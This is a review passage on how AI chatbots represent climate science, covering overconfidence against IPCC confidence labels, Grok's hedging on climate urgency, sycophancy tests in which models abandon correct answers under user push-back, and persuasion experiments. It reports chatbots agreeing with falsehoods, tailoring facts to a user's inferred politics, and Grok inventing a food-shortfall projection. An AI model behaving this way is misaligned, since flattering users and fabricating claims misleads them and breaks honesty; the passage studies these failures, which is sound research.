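Lacombe and colleagues provide the figures that Tamang's accounts lack. They used ClimateX, a collection of 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's latest full set of reports, each of which ends with a confidence label. They hid the label on 300 sentences, asked models to supply it, and scored the answers from 0 to 3 as in the example above:

bias = average of (model's score − experts' score)

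A positive figure means that the model was more confident than the experts. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correct labels | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% | +0.226 |
| GPT-4 | 42.4% | +0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.283 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% | −0.001 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | +0.444 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0% | +0.230 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.066 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | +0.030 |

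Over 300 statements, GPT-4o's labels were a net 85 steps too high. The tendency is clear but not large, since most users would hardly notice "high" in place of "medium" in one answer out of four. If a typical error is about one step, an average over 300 statements has a margin of error of roughly 0.11 steps, so the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. Llama 3 8B got most of the labels wrong but had no bias on average, because its errors in the two directions cancelled out.

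More reasoning made the overconfidence worse. Lacombe and colleagues varied how many tokens (short pieces of text) Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to write out intermediate steps before answering. With none, its ratings were 6% too high on average, and with 384 tokens they were 21.3% too high. Accuracy rose slightly at first, from 41.7% to 45.0%, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens. The researchers suggest that long chains of reasoning may introduce spurious arguments.

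Web search removed almost all the errors, but the test made this easy. The IPCC prints the confidence label at the end of the sentence, so a model that searches for the sentence may find the label beside it. The result shows that a chatbot can report the IPCC's confidence when it finds the right page, but not how well it would judge a claim in the user's own words or one that the IPCC has not rated.

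Without search, later models have improved only modestly. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) tested four GPT models on the same kind of task, and GPT-4.5-preview did best, at 51.33%. That is about 12 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo but still below the 53.7% that Lacombe and colleagues report for a much smaller model trained on the rest of the ClimateX sentences. Neither study covers a model released in 2026.

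### Trust in science or alarm about the climate

A model could overrate the IPCC's findings because it exaggerates danger or because it overrates scientific statements in general. Good evidence supports the second explanation. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and LLMs rate scientific conclusions, including generics (general statements without a quantity, such as "warming reduces crop yields"). The LLMs gave higher ratings than both groups of people across the fields tested. The study suggests that, to limit misinformation, developers may train models to treat scientific sources as reliable, which could also lead the models to overrate scientific conclusions.

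Chatbots show a similar tendency when summarising research. According to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, researchers analysed 4,900 chatbot summaries of papers on subjects from coffee to beliefs about climate change. Some chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human summarisers to stretch a finding beyond what the paper supported. Asking for accuracy made this more likely. Assigning the role of climate scientist may have had a similar effect in Tamang's study, if models associate expertise with firm statements more than with careful qualification.

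The role could also have led the models to express what scientists think when they are not writing for the IPCC. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* surveyed IPCC authors and found that most expected warming to exceed the Paris targets. The IPCC does not assess how likely each emissions scenario is, so a model that accurately imitated a worried scientist might sound gloomier than the report. However, the survey concerned future emissions, while Tamang's models rated findings about impacts, so pessimism about climate policy would explain only part of any gap between the models' ratings and the report.

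There is also some evidence that models lean towards alarm. In the second part of *Climate in the Machine*, Tamang mapped the concepts in the models' responses and found that the models that overestimated focused more on risk and drew on a narrower range of ideas than the baseline model. They could have picked this up from their training text. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used LLMs to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six rounds of IPCC reports and from ten large American and British news outlets. The IPCC's public summaries leaned towards the more severe end of its technical summaries, and newspapers leaned further still. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets showed similar patterns.

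Newspapers overstated climate risk mostly by picking the larger numbers within the IPCC's ranges, and hardly at all by choosing worst-case emissions scenarios. An LLM trained on many news stories and few of the IPCC's technical chapters would probably learn the same emphasis. It could then overstate the expected harm even if every figure it gave fell within the IPCC's ranges.

The study also makes the IPCC harder to use as a yardstick, because a chatbot whose answers match the public summary would look slightly alarmist beside the technical one. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public*, by contrast, argues that IPCC assessments are conservative because they have to satisfy so many scientists and governments, and that they tend to exclude high-end estimates. Both criticisms could be right, since the IPCC may set its ranges too low and then emphasise the upper part of them in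 its summaries. If so, an answer that looks exaggerated beside the technical reports could be more accurate than they are.

### Grok in May 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot playing down the danger is Grok 3's hedging about whether climate change is an urgent threat, though its answers varied. Scientific American reports that when a journalist repeated the question a few days later, the answer also included the claim that "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water". The third answer was that the planet would endure but that farming, infrastructure, economies and vulnerable species faced the most immediate risks, a view many scientists would accept.

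Grok also cited NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration as authorities, then contrasted them with sceptics such as Bjørn Lomborg, who argues that adapting to climate change is cheaper than drastic cuts in emissions. His argument is about policy, and a chatbot can report it without denying any science. Grok's remark that some climate models show "gradual changes over centuries, not imminent collapse" is more misleading, because it rebuts a claim about sudden collapse that the user had not made and leaves out the harm that warming already causes.

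Théo Alves Da Costa, an AI engineer who heads the French non-profit Data for Good, told a journalist that Grok made misleading claims about 10% of the time and that no other major model did. The claims included old arguments about solar cycles and natural variability. The journalist's article doesn't explain how he counted the claims.

The cause is uncertain. Musk had promised to rid Grok of liberal ideas, so political pressure on the developer is plausible, but Grok also draws on posts from X, which contain a lot of climate denial and could have had the same effect.

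Later tests of Grok had mixed results. In the policy exercise by Lechtenbörger and colleagues, Grok 4 mostly chose measures that would lower emissions, and in Earth Hero's informal comparison, Grok named fossil fuels among the main causes of warming, as the other chatbots did. In the German survey by Kunkel and colleagues, however, both Grok models gave some of the least pro-environmental answers. None of these tests repeated the question about urgency, so they don't show whether the current version would still hedge on it.

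### Other evidence of understatement

False balance, the fault in Grok's first answers, seems to be rare in other models when the question concerns a settled fact. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral on common myths and on settled facts, such as human activity being the main cause of warming since 1950. False balance stayed rare even when the user expressed doubts, and the answers scored close to the maximum for faithfulness to the consensus. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are far smaller than the leading chatbots. A long argument with a user can also weaken such answers.

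Models are more likely to understate quantities. GPT-5 slightly underestimated the average rise in local July temperatures, and Mistral-small-3.1 underestimated it by more. Most of the models that Kunkel and colleagues tested valued a tonne of carbon dioxide well below the German Environment Agency's estimate of the damage it does. That gap is larger, but it is weaker evidence of understatement because economists disagree about how much weight to give future generations.

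An answer can also understate the risk without saying anything false. Almost all the stories ChatGPT wrote about climate change in 2023 ended with a healed planet, and none of the seven chatbots in the Earth Hero comparison mentioned how fast emissions would have to fall. A reader could be left thinking that the problem is serious but under control.

### Certainty in longer answers

Choosing a label from a list is an artificial task, since users read paragraphs. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of certainty in full answers, though it is now dated. It collected answers to 300 climate questions from models of that time, including GPT-4. Raters judged the answers on eight qualities, using a list of 30 specific problems. Four qualities concerned presentation, such as clarity and tone. The other four were accuracy,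 specificity, completeness and the handling of uncertainty.

The answers did better on presentation than on content, so a user who judged them by how well they read would have trusted them too much. A low score for handling uncertainty doesn't by itself show that an answer exaggerated the danger. The answer may have stated a tentative projection as fact, or it may have hedged something that scientists have settled.

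Newer models know more, but in the UNESCO and UCL report even the best ones were much worse at judging whether evidence supported a claim than at answering textbook questions. Judging evidence is closer to the skill needed to convey uncertainty well. Schäfer and colleagues' 2026 review also describes accuracy, completeness and context as continuing problems, though most of the studies it cites tested models that developers have since replaced. No one seems to have repeated the full set of ratings by Bulian and colleagues on current models, so it is unclear whether the gap between style and content has closed.

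### Why the tests point both ways

The choice of statements can decide whether a model appears to overstate or understate the experts' confidence. Suppose confidence is scored from 0 (low) to 3 (very high), and a model answers "high" to everything. On a test with equal numbers of low, medium, high and very high statements, the experts' average is 1.5, so the model's bias is +0.5. On a test made up only of very high statements, its bias is −1. A researcher using the first test would call the model overconfident, while one using the second would say that it downplays the science.

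Real tests differ in much the same way. Lacombe and colleagues included many uncertain findings and report that models mainly overrated confidence in the low- and medium-confidence statements. Any model that can't tell the statements apart would probably show some of this pattern, because it can only misjudge a low-confidence statement by rating it too high. Tests of false balance use settled facts, where a model can err only by sounding too uncertain. A chatbot could therefore make tentative findings sound too certain and firm ones not certain enough, and both kinds of study would be correct.

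The way researchers ask also affects the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of +0.066 when it received the ClimateX statements one at a time and +0.353 when it received all 300 together. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Assigning the role of a climate scientist raised the ratings in Tamang's study, and some change xAI made to Grok made its answers less urgent. A result from one model with one prompt is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

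The evidence is too thin to say whether chatbots as a group exaggerate climate risk or play it down. There is good evidence that most models tested up to 2025 were more confident in the IPCC's statements than the IPCC was, though the bias was small in the best of them. That error concerns certainty, and the few direct tests of quantities, such as local warming, lean slightly toward understatement.

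An answer can err in opposite directions on certainty and severity. A chatbot might say that the sea "will rise by 60 centimetres to a metre" under the highest emissions. This overstates the certainty, because the IPCC calls that range only likely, and understates the severity, because it omits the possibility of nearly two metres. A test that scored only confidence would record an overstatement and miss that the answer tells someone planning a sea wall too little about the danger.

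## How answers shift towards the user's own beliefs

A chatbot that describes sea-level rise correctly to one person may describe it differently to someone who thinks scientists exaggerate the danger. Most of the tests described so far used neutral questions, so they could not detect this sycophancy. When tests add a user's beliefs or objections, some chatbots easily abandon correct climate answers, although the size of the effect depends heavily on the question and the model.

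### Why training can reward agreement

Post-training makes a model produce more of the answers that raters prefer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites a theoretical result that training amplifies agreement whenever the reward favours agreeing with the user over correcting them.

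A simplified calculation shows how large the amplification can be. Developers often fit a reward score *r* to the raters' choices, so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a large change in a model's answers. Suppose answer A agrees with a user's mistake, answer B corrects it, and raters choose A 55% of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In the ideal case, a common training method multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(difference/*β*), where a smaller *β* lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. If *β* is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times. Training would therefore raise a model's rate of agreeing with the mistake from 20% to about 65%.

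The same calculation leads to less agreement when raters prefer the correction, as they probably do on facts they know well. Developers can also train against agreement directly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of leading questions, cites a document that describes a training reward meant to reduce sycophancy.

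Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author of the report with UCL, told Kitson that models have a "design flaw" because they are "incentivised to agree with their user". But a model can also give in because it doesn't know the answer, and training it to be less agreeable would not teach it the answer. Yang and colleagues gave models logic puzzles and then insisted on a wrong solution. On the hardest type, models adopted the wrong solution in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not reliably solve, and in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could.

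### Identity, leading questions and disagreement

Users can reveal their beliefs by describing themselves ("I don't like scientists"), asking a leading question ("Climate models are always wrong, aren't they?") or disputing a correct answer. A self-description may not mention the climate, so the model has to infer what the user believes about it, whereas a leading question includes the belief. When a user disputes a correct answer, the model has to contradict what it has just written in order to agree.

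A model that keeps its answer under one kind of pressure may change it under another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, to judge whether people had acted wrongly in 240 short moral stories. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or mildly disputed the verdict without offering another. The researchers took the share of verdicts that changed under each kind of pressure and subtracted the share that changed when the user simply asked again.

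| Model | Extra changes after an opposing opinion | Extra changes after a mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across ten of the models, the rankings under opinions and under disputes were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01). Moral stories differ from climate facts, but this result is a good reason not to use a push-back test to predict how a chatbot would respond to a leading question.

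*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* provides the best evidence on how models respond when a user expresses doubt while asking a climate question. The small models it tested rarely retreated into false balance. Llama asserted the consensus more often when the user sounded sceptical. To check that this was more than a change of tone, the researchers had a judge compare pairs of answers, and it rated the answer to the sceptic as firmer in 63.6% of pairs. Qwen softened its tone but kept its position. Expressing concern about the climate instead of doubt had little effect on any of the models.

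These results don't hold for every subject. When the user sounded sceptical about vaccines, Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker. Mistral's answers hardly changed in response to climate scepticism, apparently because the model did not represent that scepticism clearly. The researchers could tell from Mistral's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical only 72% of the time, compared with 100% for the other two models.

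### The UNESCO and UCL push-back experiment

According to Global Issues, researchers working on the UNESCO and UCL report challenged correct climate answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and some models agreed with falsehoods, such as that something other than carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. About eight in ten of the changes came at the first challenge.

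Heath reports in the Royal Geographical Society's magazine that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Das gives the same range, and EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) attributes it to UCL, which led the research.

The "eight in ten" figure is a share of the answers that changed, not of all answers. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a user disputes all 90. If accuracy then falls by 33 points, 33 answers have changed, and eight in ten of those is about 26.

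| Stage | Answers that change | Correct answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Before any challenge | – | 90 |
| After simple disagreement | 26 | 64 |
| After claimed expertise and fabricated evidence | 7 | 57 |

Simple disagreement therefore overturns 26 of the 90 correct answers, or 29%. If it had overturned eight in ten, accuracy would have fallen by 72 points, more than twice the reported drop. Kitson misreports the figure differently, as the share of models that changed their responses, although all 15 did.

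In this example, claimed expertise and fabricated evidence overturn only 7 of the 64 remaining answers, or 11%. They come after simple disagreement, when the least stable answers have already changed, so the low rate doesn't show that they are less persuasive. To compare the challenges fairly, researchers would have to vary which comes first.

Some answers might also have changed even if the user hadn't disagreed. When Huang and Zhang simply asked again, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in one part of their arithmetic test. Published accounts of the UNESCO and UCL experiment don't mention such a comparison, so it's unclear how much of the 31 to 35 points comes from agreeing with the user.

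A longer argument can weaken a chatbot's statements of fact while strengthening its corrections of myths. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested the small models over five turns of growing scepticism about the climate. Llama's average assertiveness score barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of settled fact weakened by 0.38 points and its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. Llama's training data may have contained many rebuttals of familiar myths and fewer defences of plain facts. The test included few items, so the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable.

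### Newer models and harder questions

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a similar test of eight current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3. The user asked a neutral question and then pushed a particular answer three times. In 84% of the cases where a model ended up adopting the user's answer, the shift began at the first push, close to the UNESCO and UCL figure. This test did vary the type of pressure from the start. Models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations when the user just repeated it and in 12.9% when the user added a bad argument, such as an appeal to expertise or popularity.

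However, the models almost never gave up facts they could check easily. The next table shows how often they adopted the user's answer for each type of question, with a roughly similar environmental question invented as an example.

| Type of question | User's answer adopted | Comparable environmental question |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked fact | 1.3% | Is carbon dioxide a greenhouse gas? |
| Logic puzzle that takes many steps to check | 29.7% | Could changes in the sun explain recent warming? |
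| Contested policy | 13.1% | Should governments ban new oil wells? |
| Personal choice | 77.0% | Should I spend my savings on solar panels or a heat pump? |

The 1.3% seems to conflict with the fall of 31 to 35 points in the UNESCO and UCL experiment. One likely reason is that many climate claims are harder to check than the capital of France, one of the facts in Yang and colleagues' test. To reject the claim that the sun caused recent warming, for example, a model has to connect measurements of solar output with the cooling of the upper atmosphere. Fabricated evidence is even harder to reject, because a model can't refute a made-up study from memory. Yang and colleagues also counted only conversations that ended with the model adopting the user's answer, whereas in the UNESCO and UCL experiment a retreat into "scientists are unsure" could count as a loss of accuracy.

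The models may also differ. Neither Global Issues nor EconoTimes names the 15 models in the push-back experiment, so it is hard to tell whether they were older than the eight that Yang and colleagues tested. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Huang and Zhang included climate questions, so there is no direct comparison.

More reasoning helped when the model could work out the answer. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the wrong solution to the hardest puzzles in 19.2% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 12.5%. Neither did so at the maximum setting. On personal choices, Claude's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%. A reasoning model might therefore defend the physics of warming but still go along with a user's views on what to buy.

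The differences between developers were largest on questions without a correct answer. On contested policies such as gun control and immigration, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4% of conversations, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 51.4%. Grok's result is surprising because an earlier version had adapted to a user's apparent beliefs about the climate more than its rivals did.

### Global Witness's two users

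In its November 2025 test, Global Witness examined whether ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok would guess a user's climate views from other beliefs. Its researchers posed as one of two users and began each conversation with a short self-description that didn't mention the climate. One user liked scientists, supported Covid-19 lockdowns and trusted institutions and mainstream media. The other disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and Covid-19 wasn't real, and preferred "online influencers who I can trust to tell me the truth".

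The researchers then asked each chatbot the same seven questions in the same order. They asked what might interest the user about COP30, whether to worry more about the climate or the economy, and whom to trust on the climate. They also asked for two social media posts that would get a lot of engagement, one about the climate and one about COP30. Finally, they asked whether to stop using the chatbot because of its energy and water use, and whether to support the presence of oil and gas companies at COP30.

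The answers about whom to trust show the differences most clearly.

| Chatbot | Recommended to the user who trusted science | Recommended to the user who distrusted science |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Climate scientists and journalists | "Climate truth-tellers", including people whom the website Desmog lists as spreading climate misinformation |
| ChatGPT | Climate scientists, international institutions and established media | Climate scientists, plus sceptics labelled as needing caution |
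| Meta AI | Climate activists and official climate bodies | Nearly the same |

Grok changed its factual claims as well as the names it gave. It told the distrustful user that the climate "crisis" was uncertain and that "you'll feel policy pain long before any weather pain". It also claimed that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation had projected a 15% shortfall in calories by 2030 under net zero policies. Global Witness could not find this projection. When drafting posts, Grok called people at the conference "globalist parasites" and offered to add more violent imagery.

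Before listing any sceptics, ChatGPT told the distrustful user that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and it warned that other researchers dispute many of the sceptics' claims. But elsewhere it presented "is the sky getting warmer" as an open question behind the conference. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) ranks ChatGPT "close behind" Grok, which seems unfair given those warnings. Neither xAI nor OpenAI responded to Global Witness.

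The test provides good evidence that these answers occurred, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would recur. Suppose a chatbot recommended sceptics in 30% of its replies, whatever the user believed. If researchers asked once as each user, there would still be a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that only the distrustful one received such a list. Grok showed the pattern in several answers, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but those answers came from one conversation, so an early one could have influenced the rest. Scientific American had found earlier in 2025 that Grok's answer to the same climate question varied even when the user revealed no beliefs.

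The two users also differed in several ways. The distrustful one asked for influencers, so Grok may have been following a stated preference about sources more than guessing the user's opinion on the climate. Changing one sentence of the self-description at a time would separate these explanations. Both users described themselves, so the test also can't show whether Grok's answers got worse for the distrustful user or better for the trusting one. Global Witness does not appear to have repeated the test on later versions of the chatbots.

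### When adapting to the user is good communication

People explain climate change differently to a farmer and a banker, and a chatbot should be able to do the same. ChatGPT told the distrustful user that, even for someone who doubts the mainstream account, "investing in efficiency can make economic sense too". This is true for any reader and gives the user a reason he might accept. Grok, however, invented a food projection, which is false regardless of which of the two users reads it.

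This suggests swapping the two users' answers as a simple check. If the trusting user could read the distrustful user's answer without learning anything false, the chatbot has probably only changed its examples or emphasis. The check also covers certainty, so a gentler tone like Qwen's is harmless if the reader still understands that the finding is settled.

An answer can pass that check and still mislead through its choice of facts. Global Witness considered many of Grok's criticisms of COP30 legitimate, including those about the presence of fossil fuel lobbyists and the failure to cut emissions. But if one person reads only about the failures of climate policy while others read about the damage from warming, that person gets a lopsided picture, even if each sentence is accurate. The chatbot would also be selecting facts based on a stereotype, since a person can distrust vaccines and still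 accept climate science.

Meta AI avoided this problem by treating both users alike. Its answers were safer than Grok's, but a list of official bodies may not help someone who distrusts institutions much. Explaining how independent groups check temperature records might have helped him more, without changing any facts.

The answers to some questions, such as whether to worry more about the climate or the economy, depend partly on the user's values and circumstances. Someone about to lose a job could reasonably answer differently from someone whose house keeps flooding. A chatbot should take that into account, but it shouldn't change what it says about flood risk to fit the user's politics.

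Changing an answer after an objection can also be right. How much an objection should count depends on how sure the model was and on how informative the objection is:

odds that the answer is right, after the objection = odds before / *k*

Here *k* is how many times as likely the user is to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. If *k* is 3, an objection divides the odds that the answer is right by 3. Suppose a model has 99% confidence that carbon dioxide is the main driver of recent warming. The odds fall from 99 to 33, so its confidence should fall only to 97%. If it has only 60% confidence about which river floods a certain village, and a resident objects, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5. The chance that it was right is then only 33%, so it should reconsider its answer. Chatbots have little information about many districts, so a model trained never to back down would keep repeating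 its local mistakes to the people best placed to correct them.

### People who already doubt climate science

For someone who rejects climate science altogether, *k* is close to 1, because he would object to a correct answer almost as readily as to a wrong one. The model should therefore give his objection very little weight, yet he is also the user most likely to object. Published accuracy scores measure only first answers. In the example of 100 questions, someone who accepted every first answer would get 90 correct ones, while someone who disputed them all would end up with 57.

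A reversal may also do more harm than an ordinary mistake. If a chatbot explains that carbon dioxide drives warming and then withdraws the statement, a doubter could take the change as an admission that the science was weak. The doubter couldn't know that the model might have changed its answer after any objection. These conversations are also private, so other people can rarely correct the error as they might in a public post.

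Chatbots that store information about users could shift their answers even for people who never argue with them. The distrustful user in the Global Witness test revealed his views in the same conversation, but a chatbot could infer the same distrust from a remark about vaccines stored months earlier. This is plausible because a stored preference for a publisher changed the sources that models cited in Hagar's election test, though nobody seems to have tested it with climate questions.

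Doubters don't always get worse answers. Llama stated the consensus more firmly to sceptics, Meta AI gave the two users nearly the same answers, and some experiments have found that conversations with chatbots reduce climate scepticism. The answers depend a lot on which chatbot doubters use and how they ask. Yang and colleagues advise users to ask the question without suggesting an answer, but people with strong views are probably the least likely to do that.

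## What chatbot answers do to people's understanding of climate change

Conversations with chatbots have made some people less sceptical about climate change, at least for a while. Most of the experiments behind this finding tested whether a chatbot can persuade people to accept the scientific consensus. They offer little evidence on how people are affected by the slants that audits have found, such as chatbots blaming governments far more often than investors.

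### From an answer to a belief

For a slanted answer to change someone's view, the person has to ask a chatbot about the subject, take in the slanted part of the answer, trust it and remember it. Other sources must also fail to correct it. The share of a population whose view changes is therefore a product:

share = P(ask) × P(take in) × P(trust) × P(remember) × P(not corrected)

Each probability applies only to the people who got through the previous step. Suppose that in one year 20% of adults ask a chatbot who is responsible for deforestation, and the answer names only ranchers. Half of those adults take this in, and half of those trust it. If 35% of the people who trust it remember it, and 80% of those hear nothing to correct it, the slant changes the views of 1.4% of adults. These figures are invented, and people who ask repeatedly have more chances to absorb the slant. But the calculation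 shows how a slant that appears in every answer could change few people's views.

The evidence is best for the first step, that people use chatbots. Remshard and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, when it was 58% among those under 30. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in September 2026.

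Fewer people use chatbots for science. *The perception and use of generative AI for science-related information search* (Greussing, Guenther and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,320 people in seven countries in July and August 2023. About 13% used ChatGPT regularly, and 67% of those users, or 9% of the whole sample, had looked up science-related information with it. Regular use was highest in Taiwan, at 26%, and lowest in Australia and Denmark, at 9%. Schäfer and colleagues report that 62% of ChatGPT users relied on it for science questions by 2024. These surveys covered science in general, so the share who ask about the climate is smaller. The seven countries in the 2023 survey are also all wealthy.

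People can absorb a slant without noticing it, and noticing it seems to weaken its influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people led to see a chatbot as politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and their general trust in chatbots fell by 0.10. An omission is harder to spot than a political opinion, so people may not resist it as much.

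Trust in chatbots is moderate. Greussing and colleagues' respondents averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of trust in generative AI, and Fage-Butler (2026) also found moderate trust in a 2024 survey of 514 people in Denmark. Users who had asked ChatGPT about science were almost as satisfied with its answers as with Google's results (4.0 against 4.1 out of 5). However, they may not be good judges of the answers. On three true-or-false statements about the quality of AI's information, the whole sample averaged 1.5 correct, the score expected from random guessing, although many people chose "I don't know".

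Less is known about what people remember of a chatbot's answer. Remshard and colleagues cite research in which people gained shallower knowledge from LLMs than from web searches. They suggest that searching makes people take a more active part. If so, people may quickly forget the details of a chatbot's answer, whether accurate or slanted.

Schäfer and colleagues report that television and mainstream news are still people's main sources of climate information, so a viewer who has read a chatbot's false claim about sea level may later hear the right figure. But news can't correct a slant that it shares. ChatGPT's 2023 climate stories blamed humanity as a whole, and so did similar accounts in leading newspapers, which would have reinforced that slant for someone who read both.

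### Chatbots told to change people's minds

Most experiments on attitudes give the chatbot the goal of persuading people, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't have. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people for their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 gave one. The most common were that climate change has natural causes (15%), that the problem felt overwhelming (10%) and that climate policies would harm the economy (8%).

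The researchers then divided these people at random into three groups. One group talked with an LLM instructed to address their reservation. Another talked with it about something irrelevant, and the third did the same and then read a standard message about the scientific consensus. The tailored conversation significantly weakened people's conviction in their reservation, while the consensus message did not. Both made general attitudes more favourable to climate action, but the conversation had a larger effect, especially on people's willingness to accept sacrifices. It also reduced Republicans' reservations substantially, though by less than those of Democrats and independents.

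The method follows an earlier study of conspiracy theories, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Its researchers gave the model each participant's written reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and a rating of how strongly they believed it. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Schäfer and colleagues report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted at least two months.

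Tailored arguments don't always work on climate beliefs. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* describes a study in which conversations with ChatGPT made people less certain of most false or unsupported beliefs, and 29% switched to a more accurate one. The exceptions were two beliefs common among Republicans, one about the causes of climate change and one about the safety of Covid-19 vaccines. Participants in Czarnek and colleagues' study chose their own reservation, which may have been easier to shift than a belief the researchers picked because it divides the parties.

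Chatbots may also become less accurate when they are used to persuade. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that in experiments on several political issues, including climate change, arguments packed with information were the most convincing, but the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. This doesn't always happen. *Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with three-round ChatGPT conversations and 2,405 participants who had negative beliefs about wind farms. Participants came to agree less with misinformation and to support wind policy more, and fact-checking found no clear case of ChatGPT introducing misinformation of its own. However, the conversations did not always work better than fixed text.

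There is no good evidence that LLMs are more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between the two. Results varied widely between studies, and much of the variation was explained by the combination of model, type of conversation and subject. If chatbots have an unusual influence on climate opinion, it is probably because so many people use them.

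The weakest results come from Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*. They tested persuasion about climate change and single-use plastic on 1,129 American adults. Some read a fixed text, and others talked with a chatbot for up to five rounds. In one version, the chatbot asked about their lives and adapted to them. The researchers repeated the experiment with LLMs playing the same 1,129 people, then with LLMs playing 1,200 invented ones. The table gives some of the average changes, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

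| Measure | Real people | Simulated versions of them | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |

After the conversation, the simulated people even reported using much less plastic than before, though there had been no time for their habits to change. The researchers suspect that the models gave socially desirable answers. If the researchers had tested only simulated people, they would have concluded that the chatbot worked very well.

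The researchers had chosen their methods of persuasion by comparing seven in 15,000 conversations with simulated people and taking the four that did best, such as asking people to imagine their future selves. Almost none of these made a significant difference to real people. The methods that changed simulated people's climate beliefs most tended to change real people's least (a correlation of −0.89), although a comparison of four methods is too small to establish a pattern. Models also misjudge the climate opinions of particular groups, so a campaign that used them both to describe its audience and to test its messages could be wrong about what its audience believes and about which messages would persuade them.

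The small effect that Doudkin and colleagues found in real people doesn't necessarily contradict Czarnek and colleagues' results. They measured broad attitudes and intentions, which rest on many beliefs, while Czarnek and colleagues' clearest result concerned the single objection that each person had raised and the chatbot had answered. Doudkin and colleagues' comparison group also read persuasive text, which left less room for the chatbot to make a difference.

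### Why one effect lasted and another faded

In Czarnek and colleagues' study, about 35% to 40% of the effect remained after a month. Hornsey and colleagues (2025), in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, also found that conversations with ChatGPT reduced scepticism. But Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes the effects as small, inconsistent and prone to shrink. According to Remshard and colleagues, they had disappeared after two weeks.

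The different follow-up times make the conflict sharper. If an effect fades at a steady rate and 36% is left after 30 days, the share left after 14 days is

0.36^(14/30) ≈ 0.62

At that rate, Hornsey and colleagues should still have found about three-fifths of their effect.

Chance could explain part of the gap, because small effects are hard to detect. Suppose a conversation shifts attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations in a study with 300 people in each group. The margin of error is about 0.16, so the researchers would just detect the effect. If the effect shrank to 0.12 after two weeks, it would fall within the margin, and they could reasonably report that it had disappeared. A larger initial effect could shrink by the same proportion and still be detectable.

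The studies also measured different things. Czarnek and colleagues tracked a specific doubt, such as the idea that volcanoes or the sun cause the warming. Someone who learns a good answer to that doubt may retain it. Hornsey and colleagues measured general scepticism, which depends on a person's politics and whom they trust as well as on facts. A sceptic could give up one argument in a conversation and return to the same overall view within days, supported by other arguments.

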